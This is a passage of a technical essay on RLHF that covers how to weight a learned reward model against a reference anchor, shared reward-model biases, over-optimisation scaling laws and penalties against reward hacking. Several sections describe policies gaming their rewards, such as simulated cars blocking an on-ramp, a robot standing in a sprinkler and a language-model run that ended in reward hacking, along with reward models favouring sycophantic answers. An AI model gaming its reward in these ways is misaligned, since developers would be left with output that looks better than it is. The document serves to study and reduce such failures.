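Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, put the loss in terms of numbers. A group of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. The number is easy to derive when all n sources have the same variance v and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Their average then has a variance of v·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of k independent sources has a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives

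k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between sources | Two sources are worth | Ten sources are worth | No number is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of sources is worth no more than two independent ones, which is why Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. In a later paper, Clemen and Winkler (1986) link positive dependence between experts to the information they share. Language models share a lot of information because developers train them on much the same public text.

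### When the best weight is negative

High correlation can push the best weight outside the range from zero to one. With an unbiased reward, λ\* exceeds 1 when its numerator exceeds its denominator:

σ_u² − σ_bu > μ² + σ_u² + σ_b² − 2σ_bu, which simplifies to σ_bu > μ² + σ_b²

The reward thus gets a negative weight when the covariance is larger than the anchor's mean squared error, and the anchor gets a negative weight when the covariance is larger than the reward's variance. If neither component is biased, both weights are positive if and only if ρ is less than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is the condition Claeskens and colleagues give.

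In the running example, the reward's weight never becomes negative because the covariance can't exceed 2, the anchor's mean squared error. If the anchor had no bias, the reward's weight would be negative whenever the correlation ρ exceeded 0.5, because the anchor's standard deviation is half the reward's. At ρ = 0.9, the best weights would be 1.57 for the anchor and −0.57 for the reward. This mixture would have a mean squared error of 0.54, compared with 1 for the anchor alone.

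The explanation in *Too similar to combine* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) is that highly correlated forecasts tend to be on the same side of the truth, with the noisier one further away. Suppose the correlation is perfect and the reward's error is always double the anchor's. If the reward scores an answer 8 and the anchor scores it 7, the errors must be 2 and 1, and the true value is 6. To get 6, the developer doubles the anchor's score and subtracts the reward's, using the reward only to measure the anchor's error.

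Radchenko and colleagues point out that if one forecast equals another plus fresh noise, the noisier forecast adds no information and its best weight is zero. If an unbiased anchor has an error variance of 1, and the reward repeats all of the anchor's errors and adds independent noise of variance 3, the reward's error variance is 4 and the correlation between their errors is only 0.5. A reward can therefore add nothing to the anchor even when their errors are only moderately correlated.

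Shared bias can also produce negative weights, even when the noise is uncorrelated. Radchenko and colleagues derive this for forecasts that are predictably wrong in the same direction. This is also why a reward that overrates an answer type by 4 received a slightly negative weight in the earlier example.

Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, and Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone got good results by restricting weights to positive values. Radchenko and colleagues agree that this trimming often helps, because it makes the estimated weights less variable, but they find the cut-off of zero arbitrary. In one of their simulations, with 30 observations to fit the weight, the best weight was −0.29 and the best cut-off was −0.26. They propose choosing the cut-off by its accuracy on held-out data. On the European Central Bank's survey, their method reduced error relative to equal weights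 by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment.

Those gains are larger than most in this literature, but they are a weak argument for negative weights in RLHF. In forecasting, a negative weight only changes the number reported, whereas a negative weight on the reward would train a policy to find answers that the reward model scores low. This would be justified only while the two errors stay positively correlated.

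### Why correlated sources have unstable weights

*Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (Winkler and Clemen, 1992) identified unstable weights as an important reason that combinations that account for dependence between forecasts tend to perform poorly in practice. The table shows the effect for two unbiased components, with the best anchor weight in each entry.

| Error correlation | Anchor's standard deviation 10% below the reward's | Equal | 10% above the reward's |
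|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 2.57 | 0.50 | −1.44 |

A developer with a small sample could easily misjudge the ratio of the standard deviations by 10%. This hardly matters if the reward's and the anchor's errors are independent, but at ρ = 0.9 it determines whether the anchor gets all of the weight or almost none.

Regression on past outcomes has the same problem. According to Radchenko and colleagues, the variance of an unrestricted regression weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two forecasts. Compared with uncorrelated forecasts, the variance is about 5 times as large at ρ = 0.9 and about 25 times as large at ρ = 0.98.

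An unstable weight adds little error on answers like those used for fitting, because two scores that nearly always agree give nearly the same mixture whatever the weights. It can add much more when the answers change. For example, the weight of 2.57 in the bottom row reduces the error by 14% compared with the anchor alone while the correlation stays at 0.98. If the correlation drops to zero on new answers, the same weight produces 17 times the error of equal weights. A policy in training keeps producing new answers, so a developer who fits weights to highly correlated scores should at least keep them between zero and one.

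### What reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on how correlated the errors of real reward models and anchors are. It covers ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to classify language. Some express agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success), and others express communion, meaning relationships (love, friends).

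When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were conventionally medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' top ten included more than two about agency. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

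Christian and colleagues also found the same leanings as in the reward models in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words. This held for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It matters most for an anchor because an anchor's score is a log-probability. A Llama-based reward model and a Llama-based anchor would both lean towards agency, and a KL penalty would add the two leanings together.

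To see how much preference data it takes to remove the lean, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and never closed. The team also trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference but the amount did, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of the gap.

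Even that much data isn't always enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the others at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from other developers still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

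These results show that a reward model and an anchor from the same base can lean the same way. They don't establish that the lean is a shared error, because there is no gold label for whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever. The results also come from single-word answers, while RLHF usually trains on much longer ones. Closing the gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model wouldn't make their errors independent, since both may have moved towards the prejudices of the same annotators.

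### Rewards and writing style

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewards follow the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers that 24 models had written to real users' prompts and scored each one with five reward models. They then computed the log-probability of each answer under ten language models and divided it by the answer's length in bytes. To isolate each model's distinctive style, they subtracted the median for the other nine from that model's value.

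The correlations between these style scores and the rewards were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, though individual pairs reached 0.37. For each reward model, the table compares its correlation with its closest relative among the ten and its correlation with one model that stood out. The fifth reward model, based on the older DeBERTa, has no relative in the group.

| Reward model | Closest relative | Correlation with the relative | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B |
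|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B. If they simply favoured the style of their own base, the third column would have the larger numbers. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up styles from the AI-written answers in their preference data, which would lead models with different bases to favour similar styles.

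They describe the correlations as contamination, but a reward can also correlate with a style because answers in that style are better. Any two good scores correlate, since both depend on true value. If true values have a variance of 4 between answers and the scores have independent noise of variance 4 and 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.63 even though their errors are unrelated. Subtracting the median can instead hide shared errors, because it removes whatever the ten language models have in common, which an anchor's log-probability still contains.

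Fein and colleagues' other tests do use known right answers, and show which faults reward models share. The five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise get right, the model gave agreeing with the user a higher score 24% to 63% of the time. The models differed more in how they scored length. On school maths problems, the DeBERTa model favoured long-winded correct answers, while several newer models penalised them so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer higher.

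An anchor that scores answers by total log-probability also penalises length, so it would share this bias with the newer reward models and offset the DeBERTa model's opposite bias. The tests covered only reward models, so it is unknown whether anchors also penalise expressions of doubt or favour agreeing with users.

### Measuring the error correlation

None of these studies compares the errors of a reward model with those of its anchor. Measuring the correlation directly requires several answers to each of many prompts, a gold label for every answer, and scores from both the reward model and the anchor on the same scale as the labels. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average label from the labels and each model's average score from its scores, so that only differences between answers to the same prompt remain. The developer then subtracts the adjusted label from each adjusted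 score and correlates the two sets of errors.

Noise in the labels would distort the measured correlation between the reward's errors and the anchor's, because both are calculated from the same label. If the errors are independent with variances of 4 and 1, and the label noise has variance 1, the measured correlation is 0.32 instead of zero. The developer can solve this by collecting two independent labels for each answer and using one to calculate the reward's error and the other to calculate the anchor's. The label noise then averages out of the covariance.

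A simpler version of the test avoids the question of scale by using pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Suppose the reward ranks 25% of the pairs wrongly and the anchor 40%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 10% of the pairs. Suppose both are actually wrong on 20%. Those pairs stay wrong in any mixture with positive weights, so no such mixture can rank more than 80% of the pairs correctly. Mistaken labels would also inflate this overlap, so the test works best where an answer key exists.

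A developer could test whether a common base causes the overlap in mistakes by measuring that overlap for Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models against both a Llama and a Gemma anchor. If it does, the overlap should be larger when the bases match. Much of the material for this test already exists. Christian and colleagues have released their trained reward models, which differ in their base but not in their data or settings, and public benchmarks contain thousands of labelled answers.

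### Reducing the overlap

The oldest remedy for an unreliable reward model is to average several, a method used since the early work on RLHF in 2017. Averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each reward model's error in the running example has a variance of 4, a correlation of 0.5 with any other reward model's error, and a covariance of 1 with the anchor's error. Averaging ten reward models reduces the variance to 2.2 but leaves the covariance with the anchor at 1, so the best mixture's error falls from 1.75 to 1.55. If the reward models' errors were uncorrelated with the anchor's, the best mixture's error would fall from 1.33 to 1.05.

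Ramé and colleagues improved on ordinary averaging by merging the parameters of up to ten reward models into one. They trained these models with different data orders and settings, starting from different points in a single fine-tuning run. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Merging fails for models trained from scratch, so the reward models must all start from the same pretrained model, and merging can't remove errors they inherited from it. Eisenstein and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it.

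Another approach removes known faults from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on answers with and without a fault, such as excess length, and deleted the direction in which the two differed. This reduced biases related to length, doubt and an answer's position in a list, and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It didn't work for sycophancy, where the edit also made the models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the reward model's output layer and chooses the corrections separately for each dataset. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on a benchmark of difficult pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%.

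However, improving the reward can make the mixture less accurate. In the earlier example with a biased reward, the best mixture was more accurate when the reward's bias was −2 than when it was zero, because the negative bias partly cancelled the anchor's positive bias. A developer who edits a reward model should therefore retest the mixture and refit the weight.

The most direct remedy is to build the reward model on a different base from the policy, and in theory this could justify a large loss of accuracy. In the running example, lowering the error correlation from 0.5 to zero would be a net gain even if the reward's variance rose from 4 to almost 14. The results on agency and communion suggest that a different base would bring different leanings. But Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy have the same base.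 A reward model may judge answers more accurately when they come from a model with the same base, or a new base may do little to reduce the correlation because all the bases learned from similar text. Fein and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage may instead come from the reward model's sensitivity to style. Measuring the overlap for matched and mismatched bases would help to separate these explanations. For now, the evidence slightly favours keeping the same base.

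## What optimisation does to the errors

Every formula for the anchor weight so far assumes that the errors stay as they were when the developer measured them, but training changes them. It makes high-scoring answers more common, and some of those answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

### The optimiser's curse

Even when a reward model is unbiased, the true value of its highest-scoring answer is usually lower than the score. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose the true values of a prompt's answers are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with a variance of 4. The scores then have a variance of 5, and the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.6. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*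 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that a high score divides, on average, between true value and noise in proportion to their variances. True value therefore makes up a fifth of the winning score, or about 1.1.

A developer could correct the estimate by shrinking every score by 80%, but equal shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged and the same answer wins. Mixing in an anchor does change the winner. The anchor in the running example has a mean squared error of 2. If its errors vary between answers independently of everything else, the best of 100 answers has these averages:

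| Score used to choose | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| Equal weights | 3.96 | 1.59 |
| Anchor weight of 2/3 | 3.83 | 1.64 |
| Anchor alone | 4.34 | 1.45 |
| True value itself | 2.51 | 2.51 |

The best weight is 2/3, the same as for minimising squared error, and it stays at 2/3 however many answers the developer samples. If the developer samples 10,000 answers and selects by the reward alone, the winner's score rises to 8.6 and its true value to 1.7. The gap between score and true value grows, but choosing from more answers still raises the true value. Both results depend on errors that are normally distributed, unrelated to true value and have the same variance for every answer.

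### When more optimisation lowers true value

Gao and colleagues showed that real reward models behave worse than this. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As optimisation went on, the large model's score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

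best-of-n: true value = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true value = d·(a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues attribute the constant a partly to ordinary noise, as in the optimiser's curse. They attribute most of the decline, and hence b, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

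One of Gao and colleagues' results bears directly on the anchor weight. In their reinforcement-learning runs, true value depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise true value at any distance, so it had the same effect as ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward, which theirs were not.

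*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. The paper measures true value by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers.

The other extension concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they had no clean formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the anchor is at most

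σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reflects the cost of selection. Picking the best of n answers uses a divergence of a little under log n, and the best of n normal values is about σ·√(2·log n) above average. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about the rest.

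Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) fitted the highest true value reached very closely (R² = 0.992), and much better than √M (0.803). A curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

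On this theory, the KL budget should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the budget (if p is close to 1) and raise the gain by about 40%. For normally distributed rewards, the KL coefficient β that matches a budget K is proportional to 1/√K, so β would fall by only 29%. The worst-case theory of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, would divide β by about 32 for the same increase in data. The two results don't contradict each other, because the worst-case theory guarantees performance only against policies that the comparisons cover well, but a developer who has collected more data would choose a very different β depending on which theory they followed.

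### Rare errors that a KL penalty barely restrains

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can control reward errors depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as 1/t³ does. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

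Their proof constructs a policy that imitates the anchor nearly all the time and occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. If the probability of an answer with a reward above t is 10/t, these answers add about 10 or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence required.

| Reward level t | Probability of the rare answers | KL if the anchor exceeds t with probability 1/t³ | KL if the anchor exceeds t with probability e^(−t) |
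|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the extra reward with almost no KL divergence from the anchor. If the high rewards are errors, true value stays at the anchor's level. A KL budget does not prevent this, because the policy uses hardly any of it. A quantilizer would prevent it by capping how much more likely each answer can become, since the construction relies on making the rare answers 100,000 times as likely at t = 100 and a billion times as likely at t = 10,000.

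Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

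If reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on true value. In their example, true values are normal with variance 1. The reward is exact for answers more than 1 above or below the average, and has unbiased normal noise of variance 4 for the ordinary answers in between. Calculation shows over-optimisation: the average true value is 0.74 for answers with a reward above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.34 for those above 3. Excellent answers are rare, and noise gives some of the many ordinary answers high rewards, so a stricter threshold selects mostly overrated ordinary answers. The formula for λ\* represents the noise only by its average variance, so it does not capture this effect.

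Bounding the reward is a simple defence against heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can create a new error when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no extra incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

### A penalty set by the reward's correlation with true value

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty coefficient from a measurable property of the reward. They call a learned reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true value on what the anchor produces, though the correlation may not hold elsewhere. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true value than the anchor's.

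Their theorem uses the χ² divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the trained policy, minus 1. For any policy that never does what the anchor never does,

(gain in true value)/σ_true ≥ (1/r)·[(gain in learned reward)/σ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where σ and σ_true are the standard deviations of the learned reward and the true value under the anchor. To prove it, rescale both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and subtract r times the true value from the reward. The remainder has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the anchor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) of the gain in reward, and the rest must come from true value.

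Multiplying by σ gives an objective for training, which is to maximise

average learned reward − σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ²

The coefficient σ·√(1 − r²) is the standard deviation of the part of the reward that true value doesn't explain. In the optimiser's curse example, σ is 2.24 and r is 0.45, so the coefficient is 2, which is the standard deviation of the noise.

A policy that returns only the anchor's answers in the top half, tenth or hundredth by learned reward has a χ² divergence from the anchor of 1, 9 or 99, respectively. If rewards are normally distributed under the anchor, the theorem guarantees the following gains in true value, measured in standard deviations.

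| Correlation r | Coefficient, as a multiple of σ | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.14 | −1.69 | −11.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −4.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.86 | −0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 1.35 | 1.27 |

A negative figure means that the policy could be worse than the anchor. At r = 0.5, even choosing from the top half doesn't guarantee an improvement. The bound covers the worst possible errors. With ordinary independent noise, the gain would be positive in every cell. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any r below 1, there are problems in which an improvement exists but no policy has a positive guarantee.

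The penalty is large for the construction of Kwa and colleagues. As t goes from 100 to 10,000 in the heavy-tailed example, KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02, while χ² divergence rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

A developer has to estimate r from gold labels, but needs them only for the anchor's answers. With 100 independent labels and a true r of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.075, which leaves the coefficient between 0.82σ and 0.91σ. Noise in the labels lowers the measured r and makes the penalty stronger than necessary. As when measuring the error correlation, the developer should first subtract each prompt's average from both scores. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true value, but this bound doesn't help when the reward is as noisy as the one in the running example.

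### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments where optimising the learned or hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour.

- In a traffic simulator, the reward is average speed and true value is a short commute. Without a penalty, the controlled cars block the on-ramp so that motorway traffic can move faster.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the reward leaves out some political costs.
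- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the reward puts the cost of insulin first, while true value is the patient's health.
- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters trains a policy with 1.4 billion, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplies true value.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

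The anchor was an imitation policy in the first four. The researchers applied each penalty in two ways, comparing either the probabilities of actions, as RLHF does, or occupancy, meaning how often the policy gets into each situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the anchor in its actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

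The table gives the median true value over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher values are better. For the occupancy penalty, it shows the better of two versions, one that counts situations alone and one that counts situations and actions together.

| Environment | No penalty | Anchor | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
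| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Unpenalised training always did far worse than the anchor, and training with a well-chosen penalty always did better. Whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered more than whether it used KL or χ². For language models, χ² scored only 0.13 higher than KL, on a scale where the anchor scores 16.37, and its main advantage was reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the anchor, the χ² runs won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won 12% to 54%, because one of the five ended in reward hacking even though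 it used the same coefficient as the others.

Results for the other coefficients show what a wrong weight costs in training.

| Coefficient | True value with χ² | True value with KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

The χ² penalty beat the anchor over a hundredfold range of coefficients, while the KL penalty beat it at only two of the values tried. The losses are asymmetric in both columns. A KL coefficient about three times too large loses 0.3, and one about three times too small loses 4.1. These results give a reason to err towards the anchor that the error parabola, being symmetric, does not.

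The experiments offer less support for the coefficient formula. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best coefficient by trying several and measuring the true value each achieved. In each of the four simulators, the best result with the χ² occupancy penalty came at 0.2σ, which the formula would give only for a correlation of 0.98. A worst-case bound can be expected to give a larger coefficient than typical errors require. The language-model runs can't test the formula directly, because they penalised χ² itself instead of its square root. Their baselines also did not include an unpenalised run stopped early, which Gao and colleagues' result suggests might have done as well as the KL penalty.

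### Choosing how hard to select

A developer can also use the reward only to choose among finished answers, without training the policy on it. The candidates then always come from the anchor, so the reward model never scores answers that the anchor wouldn't write. Selection still favours overrated answers, but the developer can measure the damage in advance. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers to each test prompt once, and used that pool to calculate the results of best-of-n for every smaller n they considered.

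Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that n needs only rough tuning. If a is four times b, true value peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers. Choosing from either 6 or 22,000 answers would give three quarters of the peak gain. Erring towards too few answers takes far less computing than erring towards too many.

Two methods from 2025 address the same choice. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, tunes the strength of the reward. Wang and colleagues describe HedgeTune as essentially their own pool of scores with the anchor's weight fixed at 1 and the reward's weight kept non-negative, so it ignores a reward that is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues take a pessimistic approach in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which Aouad and colleagues list among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation.

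### Whether one weight can stay right

During training, the policy starts to produce answers that neither component has evaluated before, and the errors of both can grow. The formula's best weight, λ\*, rises or falls depending on which grows faster. The table starts from the running example, with independent errors, and compares the best weight with the original 2/3.

| Mean squared errors | Best anchor weight | Error with the best weight | Error with a weight of 2/3 |
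|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 4, anchor 2 (at the start) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Reward 12, anchor 2 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 2.22 |
| Reward 4, anchor 17 | 0.19 | 3.24 | 8.00 |
| Reward 12, anchor 17 | 0.41 | 7.03 | 8.89 |

Over-optimisation corresponds to the second row, where the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers. In the third row, the policy has become much better than its anchor, which now assigns too little probability to the new answers.

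He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, treat the second possibility as the main problem. Standard training keeps the policy close to the initial model with a KL penalty, and close to its latest version by limiting each update. He and colleagues argue that as those two models drift apart, fewer policies are close to both. They replace the fixed anchor with a blend proportional to π₀^α·π_t^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy and α is between 0 and 1. On a test of helpfulness, a judging model preferred the standard method's answers to the initial model's in 80.87% of comparisons. This rose to 88.40% with the moving anchor, and to 90.37% when they also kept the limit on each update.

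A short calculation shows what the blend does to the anchor weight. If every update reaches its optimum and the learned reward stays the same, the policy after t updates is the one that a fixed anchor would give with a coefficient of

αβ/(1 − (1 − α)^t)

With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the coefficient falls from 1 after one update to 0.24 after five and 0.15 after ten, approaching 0.1. The original anchor's share falls from 50% towards 9%. In this idealised case, moving the anchor is equivalent to weakening the original one on a schedule. This helps if the reward model remains accurate, but otherwise the policy's mistakes become part of the new anchor. The tests by He and colleagues used another language model as the judge, so they would not detect faults that the judge and the reward model share.

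Errors differ in how they affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which answers gain probability under policy gradient, the standard family of training algorithms. In the simplest version of its model, the pressure to make an answer more likely equals the answer's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. An answer that scores below average therefore loses probability, and the size of the error in its low score usually makes little difference.

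Some reward errors even help training. Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5, an excellent one has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.26. The pressure towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the excellent one. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer about 16 times as strongly at first. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can remain stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent one would gain probability. An imitation anchor tends to make the opposite error by rating common, mediocre answers highly.

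They also prove that wrong rewards for very improbable answers hardly matter, but how improbable an answer must be depends on the length of training. In their bound, the answer's initial probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. With features of length 1, each extra unit of time divides the limit by about 22,000. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore matter in a longer one, so the result is compatible with the idea that training favours strange, overrated answers.

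The analysis covers one prompt, a simplified policy and no KL penalty. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward quality that allowed for these effects usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Mean squared error has the same weakness as plain accuracy, because it counts an error equally whether training will favour or abandon the answer.

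### Re-estimating the weight during training

If the best weight drifts, a developer can periodically label some of the current policy's answers and refit the weight. In the running example, about ten labels per fit are enough to beat equal weights. Refitting works well when the errors change gradually and for most answers, as in the second and third rows of the table above, where it would cut the error by 23% and 60%.

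Raising the anchor's weight works poorly against rare, large errors. Suppose the reward model comes to overrate 1% of the policy's answers by 20 points. The reward's mean squared error rises from 4 to 8, and the best anchor weight rises from 0.67 to 0.8. With the new weight, the combined score still overrates those answers by 4 points, unless the anchor underrates them by 5, so training will keep making them more common. A sample of ten labels would also probably miss them, since a 95% chance of including even one requires about 300.

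Refitting can't correct errors that both components share. It doesn't remove the optimiser's curse either, since some noise remains at any weight and selection will favour it. If a developer keeps choosing weights by their results on one set of labels, the same effect makes those results too optimistic, so each fit needs some new labels.

If a KL penalty mostly acts like early stopping, the same labels might be more useful for deciding when to stop. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in true value of 0.3 standard deviations between two checkpoints requires about 175 labelled answers from each.

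Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers corrects the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each of k rounds starts again with the same a and b. True value then becomes d·(a − b·log d + b·log k), and its peak is k times as high and k times as far from the start. They expect this assumption to fail beyond some number of rounds. Retraining also leaves the loss from ordinary noise unchanged, and it needs far more data than refitting a weight. Gao and colleagues' reward models hardly improved on guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons.
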